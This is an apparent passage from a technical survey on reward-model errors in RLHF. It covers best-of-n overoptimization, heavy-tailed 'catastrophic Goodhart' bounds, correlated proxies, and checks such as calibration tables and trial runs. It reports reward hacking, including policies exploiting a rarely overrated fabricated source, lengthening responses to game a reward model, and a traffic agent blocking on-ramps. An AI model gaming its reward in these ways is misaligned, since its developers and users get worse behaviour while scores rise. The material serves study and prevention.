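Assume instead that the average error is small when the reference policy writes the responses. To find the average error under a different policy $\pi$, we can reweight each response by how much more often $\pi$ writes it:

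$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,|\Delta(y)|.$$

If a policy $\pi$ makes no response more than $M$ times as likely as the reference policy does, the reward model's average error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $M$ times its average error on responses from the reference policy. This bound follows from a change of measure.

A finer version uses the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, $\varepsilon$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

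$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call $C(\pi)$ the coverage coefficient. It is 1 for the reference policy itself and 1,000 for a policy that always gives a response the reference policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. Putting this bound into the three-term argument replaces $2e$ with

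$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\Big)\,\varepsilon.$$

The first part of this loss comes from good responses that the model may underrate, and the second from bad responses that it may overrate. A cautious method can keep $C(\hat\pi)$ small, but it can't avoid the first part. Huang and colleagues prove that every method will, in some cases, do worse by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ than a policy whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$. If the reference policy rarely produces good responses, even a fairly accurate reward model may not be enough to find them.

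Best-of-$n$ can return a response $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The ratio is therefore at most $n$, so $M = n$ and the average error can grow by a factor of $n$. The coverage coefficient is also at most $n$, which gives a factor of $\sqrt n$ for the root-mean-square error.

The KL divergence can stay small despite this growth. For best-of-$n$, it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, an earlier result quoted in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). At $n = 1{,}000$ this bound is only 5.9, though the average error may be 1,000 times larger than before optimization. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, that factor can reach about 22,000 when the scores span one unit.

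### A rare flaw with the highest score

Optimizing a policy can go wrong even when the reward model is almost perfect. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly right. One response in 1,000 contains a fabricated source, which makes its true reward 0. But the source raises the reward model's score to just above 1, higher than any ordinary response.

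When annotators who always choose the better response compare random pairs, the model disagrees with them only if exactly one response is flawed. This happens 0.2% of the time, so the model's ranking accuracy is about 99.8%. But best-of-$n$ returns a flawed response whenever the $n$ draws contain one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. Otherwise it returns the best of $n$ ordinary responses, worth $n/(n+1)$ on average.

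| n | Chance of a flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

As $n$ grows, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at $n = 31$ and then falls sharply. The change-of-measure bound is nearly exact at first. The average error under the reference policy is about 0.001, so the bound at $n = 100$ is 0.1, and the actual error is 0.095.

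The table is the same whether the flawed responses score 1.01 or 2, but the optimal policy under a KL penalty depends on that score. At $\beta = 0.1$, it produces flawed responses about 1% of the time if they score 1.01 and 99.5% of the time if they score 2.

### Errors unrelated to quality

The opposite case is a mediocre model with harmless errors. Suppose the true reward under the reference policy and the error are independent standard Gaussians. The gap between two learned rewards is then the true gap plus independent noise of equal variance, so the learned and true gaps have correlation $1/\sqrt2$. Two jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so the ranking accuracy is 75%.

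The optimal policy multiplies the reference density by $e^{\hat r/\beta} = e^{r/\beta}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Completing the square in each factor,

$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r - 1/\beta)^2/2},$$

and likewise for $\Delta$. Both distributions keep their shape and move up by $1/\beta$. The learned reward therefore rises by $2/\beta$ and the true reward by $1/\beta$, so half of the measured gain is real at every KL weight.

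| β | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

An error-free reward model would gain $\sqrt2$ times as much true reward at the same KL divergence. If the error has variance $s^2$ instead of 1, true reward makes up $1/(1+s^2)$ of the gain in learned reward. The same fraction applies to best-of-$n$ sampling. With an error variance of 1, the highest of 1,000 learned rewards averages 4.6, and the response with that reward has an average true reward of 2.3.

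The true reward never falls in this example, although the model ranks a quarter of all pairs wrongly. In the previous example it ranked one pair in 500 wrongly, and the true reward fell to zero. Ranking accuracy counts errors across typical pairs, but optimization depends on which responses have the highest scores and how good those responses are. (The Gaussian assumption becomes unrealistic for small $\beta$. At 0.1, the average response would be ten standard deviations better than the reference policy's average, and a real model may be unable to write anything that good.)

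### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues find that whether a KL penalty is enough to control errors depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the Gaussian.

Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average. Their theorem states that some policy then has an average learned reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct one, take the responses that score above a threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $c/t$. They score at least $t$ each, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

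$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\hat r > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost approaches zero as $t$ increases, whereas an exponential tail makes the logarithm proportional to $t$ and the cost stays constant. The table uses $c = 10$.

| Tail, $P(\hat r > t)$ | Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
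| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

A second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the reference policy has almost the same average true reward. When heavy-tailed errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high score without being any better than the model it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

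The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. With a heavy-tailed learned reward, the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the usual objective has no optimal policy. The researchers think training would more likely increase both the learned reward and the KL divergence without limit, in which case the true reward might rise too. They are more worried about developers who adjust $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. This limits the true reward but not the learned reward, so they expect the policy to make its rare overrated responses more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse.

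They also show that the problem isn't limited to KL divergence. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail (with some regularity conditions), and a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of these responses falls back to the reference level, because an enormous score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a large error combined with an excellent response.

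A penalty on the coverage coefficient $C$ would penalize changes that KL misses. In the first row of the table, the top responses become 10 million times as likely, so $C$ is about 100,000 even though the KL divergence is 0.15. In the second row, $C$ is about 100 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is $\log C$. For tails that shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 (up to scale), it proves that such a limit keeps the learned reward finite, and it bounds the reward's growth under best-of-$n$ at a rate of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. With $\theta = \tfrac12$, going from 10 draws to 1,000 multiplies that rate by 9, compared with 1.7 for Gaussian tails. These results limit how far the learned reward can be inflated, but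 a policy with a modest learned reward can still be bad.

### Light tails help only if errors are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. The Gaussian example is a special case. Their formal theorem statement leaves out independence, but they say in their discussion that it is required and that real reward models seem to violate it.

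It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality, as one of their counterexamples shows. Let the true reward be standard Gaussian. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the model scores all other responses perfectly. The highest scores then nearly always belong to middling responses with a lucky error. As $\beta$ shrinks, the true reward approaches 1 and stops there, when a perfect model would have kept improving. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0 for their version, which keeps responses above a threshold. But among the middling responses, those near 1 need the least luck to reach a high score, so the limit is 1 there too.)

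The fabricated source is a worse case. Its scores are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, yet the true reward collapses because the most overrated responses are also the worst. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are also dependent in real systems. Earlier experiments found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward, which shouldn't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed.

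One study of which tails occur in practice examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly Gaussian, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

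Because random samples rarely reach the far tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that maximize Starling's score. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more at the same KL divergence by favouring ordinary high-scoring text.

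This is decent evidence that Starling had no easy exploit of the heavy-tailed kind. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because 16,000 samples are unlikely to include one-in-a-billion responses, and a search can miss sequences that exist. The score's tail is also distinct from the error's, though Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for two heavy tails to cancel. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

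### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A reward function can be a sensible proxy and still be a poor target for optimization. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and a proxy is hackable if at least one policy that maximizes it does so.

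One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's travel time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter travel times. But the policy that maximizes average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

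The reward model that overrates fabricated sources has a correlation of 0.994 with the true reward under the reference policy, but it is still hackable because the policy that maximizes it without restriction always writes a worthless response. In the Gaussian example, the correlation is only 0.71, but optimization never lowers the expected true reward. When the true and learned rewards are jointly Gaussian, the KL-penalized optimum raises the expected true reward by their covariance divided by $\beta$, so any positive correlation is enough for an improvement. Hacking occurs only if the learned reward stops tracking the true reward among the responses that the policy moves towards.

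Laidlaw and colleagues bound the damage, and the reasoning is another change of measure. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The learned reward can then be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder $z$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $r$:

$$\hat r = \rho\, r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; z.$$

Under another policy $\pi$, the average of $z$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)\,z]$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi) - 1}$. Taking averages under $\pi$ and solving for the true reward gives

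$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,(C(\pi)-1)}\Big).$$

The quantity $C(\pi) - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is certain to beat the reference policy. A developer can compute everything on that side except $\rho$, which requires some true rewards for responses from the reference policy.

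The guarantee is conservative because it assumes that the remainder is as large as possible on the outputs the policy moves toward. In the Gaussian example at $\beta = 2$, the guaranteed gain is 0.19 and the actual gain is 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, the actual gain is 1, but the bound allows a loss of up to 0.53.

To test a chi-squared penalty on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, the median score of five runs was 16.81 for the KL penalty and 16.94 for the chi-squared penalty. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference could be due to chance.

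For agents that take many steps, the bound applies to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions, because small changes in its actions can add up. In the paper's simulated insulin pump, a proxy reward that includes the cost of insulin leads to slightly smaller doses, which over time push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the combined distribution of situations and doses recovered most of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, while penalizing only changes in the individual doses failed to improve on the base policy.

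### How much best-of-n can lose

Huang and colleagues turn the rise and fall of best-of-$n$ into a general bound. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and compare the method with some good policy whose coverage coefficient is $C$. If $n$ is large enough for the draws to cover that policy, the loss in average true reward is at most a constant times

$$R\,\frac{C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon.$$

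Drawing more responses shrinks the first term because at least one is more likely to be as good as the comparison policy's. The second term, the selection error from the change of measure, grows with $n$. Balancing the two gives a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can reduce the loss below a limit proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and all other factors are 1, the balanced loss is 0.046 and the lower limit is 0.01.

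Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of $n$ lets best-of-$n$ beat the slower rate. The same $n$ determines both how hard the method searches and how exposed it is to rare errors. In the example with fabricated sources, the best $n$ was 31, but finding it requires knowing how common the flaw is. They note that the safe number of draws for a particular prompt may be impossible to know.

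Best-of-$n$ does better if the comparison policy makes no response more than $M$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Setting $n$ to a few times $M$ is then almost certain to be enough, and the loss is about $\sqrt{M}\,\varepsilon$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This condition is much stricter than requiring a moderate $C$, because a single response can violate it.

In some cases, no choice of $\beta$ lets a KL penalty achieve the best possible rate, but a chi-squared penalty can achieve it. The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies the reference probability by $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so one badly overrated response gets much less probability than under a KL penalty. If the fabricated sources score 2, the best KL weight yields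 an average true reward of 0.68 and the best chi-squared weight yields 0.88. Best-of-31, which is unaffected by the size of the overestimate, reaches 0.94.

Aminian and colleagues analyse soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ approximates ordinary best-of-$n$, while a large $\beta$ makes the choice nearly uniform. This smoothing limits how far the resulting policy can move from the reference policy. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the KL divergence can't exceed 2, however many responses the developer draws.

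Their bound on the loss has three parts: an error term, a term that shrinks as $n$ grows, and a cost of smoothing proportional to $\beta$. The error term uses a measure of squared error that lies between the average and the maximum:

$$\beta \,\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta^2/\beta}\big].$$

For the fabricated sources with a score of about 1, this value is 0.0017 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.31 at $\beta = 0.1$. It approaches 1 for ordinary best-of-$n$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the bound more sensitive to the worst error.

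For ordinary best-of-$n$, they stress that their bound stays finite as $n$ grows, unlike the one Huang and colleagues derived. It stays finite because it depends on the largest error anywhere, $e$. As $n$ increases, the bound approaches $e$ multiplied by the sum of two coverage factors. Each factor is at least 1, so the bound can never improve on the elementary bound of $2e$.

They also tested the method on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A small language model wrote the responses, and a language model judge stood in for the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-$n$ got worse at large $n$, and smoothing reduced the decline. But with unlimited draws, soft best-of-$n$ approaches the KL-penalized optimum, which at $\beta = 0.1$ still produces fabricated sources 99.5% of the time if the reward model scores them at 2.

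## Judging a reward model before training on it

The damage from a reward error depends on the policy, so no single score for a reward model can guarantee a good training run. A developer can still rule out many bad reward models before training. It makes sense to start with ranking accuracy, which takes minutes to compute, and to do trial runs only with the models that pass the quicker checks.

### Ranking accuracy and public benchmarks

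Accuracy on held-out comparisons catches reward models that have learned little, but not biased labels or reward gaps of the wrong size.

Accuracies from different benchmarks aren't comparable. *RewardBench* (2024) uses pairs of responses on chat, reasoning and safety, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased queries from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. If a model has an independent 90% chance of scoring the correct response above each wrong one, it picks the correct response only 73% of the time. This format probably explains part of why leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark.

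Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Even a top benchmark score often brought no improvement if the reward model and policy started from different versions of the language model, or if the reward model had learned from a different kind of prompt than the policy.

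Later studies cover more specialized reward models: *ToolRM* (2025) for calls to software tools, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), *R-Align* (2026) for generative reward models, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) for individual users' tastes.

| Study | Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
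| *ToolRM* | Its own, on tool calls | Best-of-32 | 0.84 on average |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own | Best-of-n | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
| *R-Align* | Three benchmarks | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | A general multilingual one | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.32 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | Its own, on cultural knowledge | Reinforcement learning | Over 0.77 |

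The two highest correlations for best-of-$n$ are much higher than most of those for reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) had already described a mismatch between what reward models learn to do and what developers want from the final policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even reported a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the results of training on them.

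The strong result in the last row suggests that a benchmark close to the intended task is much more useful than a general one. But the same researchers designed the benchmark and chose the tasks, so the result calls for some caution. *R-Align* also reports a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark for a score that checks a generative reward model's written reasons as well as its verdict. A scalar model gives no reasons, so it can't be scored this way.

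### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

During training, the reward model scores only what the policy writes. To measure how much this matters, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They varied the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own responses and took the other comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A stronger reward model supplied all the labels and stood in for the true reward.

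| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who looked only at the public dataset would choose the first model, which is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that models of this kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Using the policy's own responses for half the prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on the public data.

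With 500 fresh comparisons, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the first model from the last. But the result describes the policy at the start of training, and the policy's responses will change during training.

### A calibration table

A reward model is calibrated if people choose the first response in 80% of the pairs where the score gap implies an 80% chance that they will. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that developers need an extra calibration step before using single scores as confidence levels, for example to block unsafe answers.

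To check calibration, a developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by the predicted probability that people prefer the first response, then compares the average prediction in each bin with how often people preferred it. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders. If the preferred response always came first, the observed rate would be 100% in every bin. Putting the higher-scoring response first, as in this invented example with 1,000 comparisons, gives the same error with half the rows.

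| Average learned gap | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Gap implied by the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 300 | 60% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 300 | 77% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 2.4 | 250 | 92% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 5.0 | 150 | 99% | 80% | 1.4 |

The calibration error is 0.12. In the first three rows, the learned gaps are twice as large as the choices imply, so the developer halves every score, and the error falls to 0.02. But the last row still has a gap of 2.5 where the choices imply 1.4. At a KL weight of 0.5, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by 148 instead of 16. This mismatch barely affects the calibration error because few pairs fall in that bin, yet the largest gaps influence the policy most. It is therefore safer to check each row than to rely on the calibration error alone.

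A useless reward model can also be well calibrated. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, and its calibration error is zero when each pair is counted in both orders. Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose the model predicts 80% for equal numbers of medical answer pairs and poem pairs, but people choose the higher-scoring response 95% of the time in medicine and 65% in poetry. These rates average 80%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated in that bin. A developer should therefore make a separate calibration table for each main kind of prompt.

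*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but imperfectly with their benchmark accuracy. The paper leaves open how much miscalibration harms the trained policy.

Some reward models also give an interval around each score. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap, and it counts confident mistakes separately from uncertain ones. In its experiments, the model's size and initialization had the largest effect on performance.

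### Changes that should not matter

A developer can also edit a response without changing its quality and see how far the score moves. The edit might repeat the answer in a closing paragraph, make the tone warmer, or turn prose into bullet points. The size of the shift means little on its own, so the developer should also introduce faults, such as a wrong date, and compare the shifts. If padding adds 0.6 to the score and a wrong date lowers it by 0.4, a padded wrong answer scores higher than a concise correct one. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench, which tests both sensitivity to subtle changes in content and robustness to style.

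The "Ties" category of RewardBench 2 applies a similar idea to questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose the right answers score between 1.0 and 3.0 and the best wrong answer scores 0.5. Every right answer beats every wrong one, but the smallest margin is 0.5, while the arbitrary spread among right answers is 2.0. RewardBench 2 penalises this because training would push harder towards one particular colour than towards being correct.

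*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, shows what can happen when such a bias is missed. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The report concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of gaming mattered more than its RewardBench score.

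Edits expose only the biases that a developer thinks to test. The developer also has to judge which edits are irrelevant, and some users do want a warmer tone, so people should compare a sample of the edited pairs.

### How scores move the policy

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$. But reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the scores themselves. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out these steps for a simplified policy. Each response $y$ has a fixed list of features $\phi(y)$. Its logit $\ell(y)$ is a weighted sum of those features, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\ell(y)}$. Let $V$ be the policy's current average learned reward. Training without a KL penalty then changes the logit at the rate

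$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,[\hat r(y) - V]\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z \ne y} \pi(z)\,[\hat r(z) - V]\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle.$$

The first term comes from the response itself. It is positive if the response scores above the policy's average, and its size depends on how often the policy writes the response. The second term comes from other responses, because when one wording of an answer gains, similar wordings gain with it. If no two responses share features and every feature list has length 1, only $\pi(y)[\hat r(y) - V]$ remains.

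In that simple case, these rates are also the gradient of the average learned reward. Since $\pi(y) \le 1$, its squared length satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,[\hat r(y)-V]^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,[\hat r(y)-V]^2,$$

and the right-hand side is the variance of the scores on the policy's responses to that prompt. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, the policy hardly moves.

### Spread of scores within a prompt

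Razin and colleagues extend this to language models in general. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is that of the reward model's scores, averaged over the training prompts. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Its ranking accuracy is 100%, but its scores have 900 times less variance than the true rewards, so the lower bound on training time is almost ten times higher than it would be with the true rewards.

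The researchers also tested a reward model that kept the exact order of the true rewards but shrank the differences between them. The policy improved more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones. On UltraFeedback, after one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general finding.

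Random scores also have a large spread, so a large spread alone doesn't make a reward model good. In another experiment, the reward model with the largest spread made the learned reward rise fastest, but it was inaccurate and the true reward lagged behind. The best reward model also differed between policies.

Ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate the spread. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so a developer comparing several reward models must first put their scores on a common scale, for instance with a fixed set of responses.

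### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The logit equation also shows that a wrong score can speed up training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses with rewards of −1 share the remaining 45%. The policy's average reward is 0, so the best response's logit grows at $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, while the mediocre one's grows at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, eight times as fast. The best response becomes less likely at first because the mediocre one's logit grows so much faster.

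Once the policy almost always writes the mediocre response, $V$ is close to 0.8. The best response still scores 0.2 above average, but the policy hardly ever writes it, so training stalls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, that response's logit falls and the policy moves straight to the best response.

Let $p$ be the best response's initial probability. Shang and colleagues prove that getting close to the best response takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ units of time when training on the true reward, but at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the wrong score. The ratio between these bounds grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 1.7 at $p = 0.001$. If the mediocre response shares features with the best one, moving towards it need not delay reaching the best one.

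| Error in the score | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | Training leads to the bad response |
| A bad but common response gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign | It loses probability anyway |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | Its effect is proportional to its probability |
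| A mediocre but common response gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy doesn't stall on it |

The third row has an exception: if the response is the best one available, a low score stops the policy from learning it.

The fourth row is consistent with the fabricated sources that ruined best-of-$n$ at one response in 1,000, because the proof requires a flaw to be far rarer than that. With feature lists of length at most 1 and score errors of at most 1, the theorem guarantees that the policy's probabilities stay within 0.01 of their error-free values for one unit of training time only if the flaw's initial frequency is below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about four in 100 billion.

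The theory simplifies real training in three ways. It uses fixed features, although a neural network's features change as it learns. It uses the exact gradient, which real training estimates from a few sampled responses. It also covers only one prompt, so it leaves out how learning on one prompt affects others.

Shang and colleagues observed the stall in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, one of which it initially met far more often than the other. When the reward gave half credit for each constraint, the model learned only the easier one. When the reward gave credit only for meeting both, the model learned both in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest.

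### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a version that counts a comparison as correct if the rejected response scores below either the chosen response or the average of the policy's own responses to that prompt. A rejected response below that average should lose probability in training even if it outscores the chosen one. This version takes little extra computation, since they estimated the average from ten responses per prompt.

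They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The table is derived from their published results. Regret is the share of the best available improvement that a developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Policy | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware |
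|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware version clearly helps with the two Llama policies. It changes almost nothing for Qwen, presumably because the untuned model's average score is so low that few rejected responses fall below it. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the individual differences are weak evidence. However, Shang and colleagues report similar trends with other data and another stand-in for the true reward.

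The best correlation is only about 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write did not consistently help. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions much worse, with negative correlations. Shang and colleagues suggest that the gap remains because rankings contain little information about the sizes of rewards, and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and responses that matter.

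### A short trial run

One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows why a developer should also try some training. It ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, the sixth-best result.

| Policy trained with it | Change in true reward | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | 70% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 1% |

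A GPT model judged the win rates. No other reward model produced a larger gain for OLMo, but the smaller Llama model collapsed. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this, since it ranked this reward model in the middle of the field. Its RewardBench 2 score was low, at 39.0, but a reward model that scored only 30.6 improved the same policy more than the one with the top score of 84.1.

A trial should use the intended policy, prompts, algorithm and KL weight. People, or at least a judge unrelated to the reward model, should then compare the trained policy's responses with the starting policy's. With a hundred comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of five percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not to choose between two good reward models. One run may not be enough, because results can vary between runs. On a different set of prompts, three runs with this reward model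 and the smaller Llama policy lowered the true reward by 0.69 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.92.

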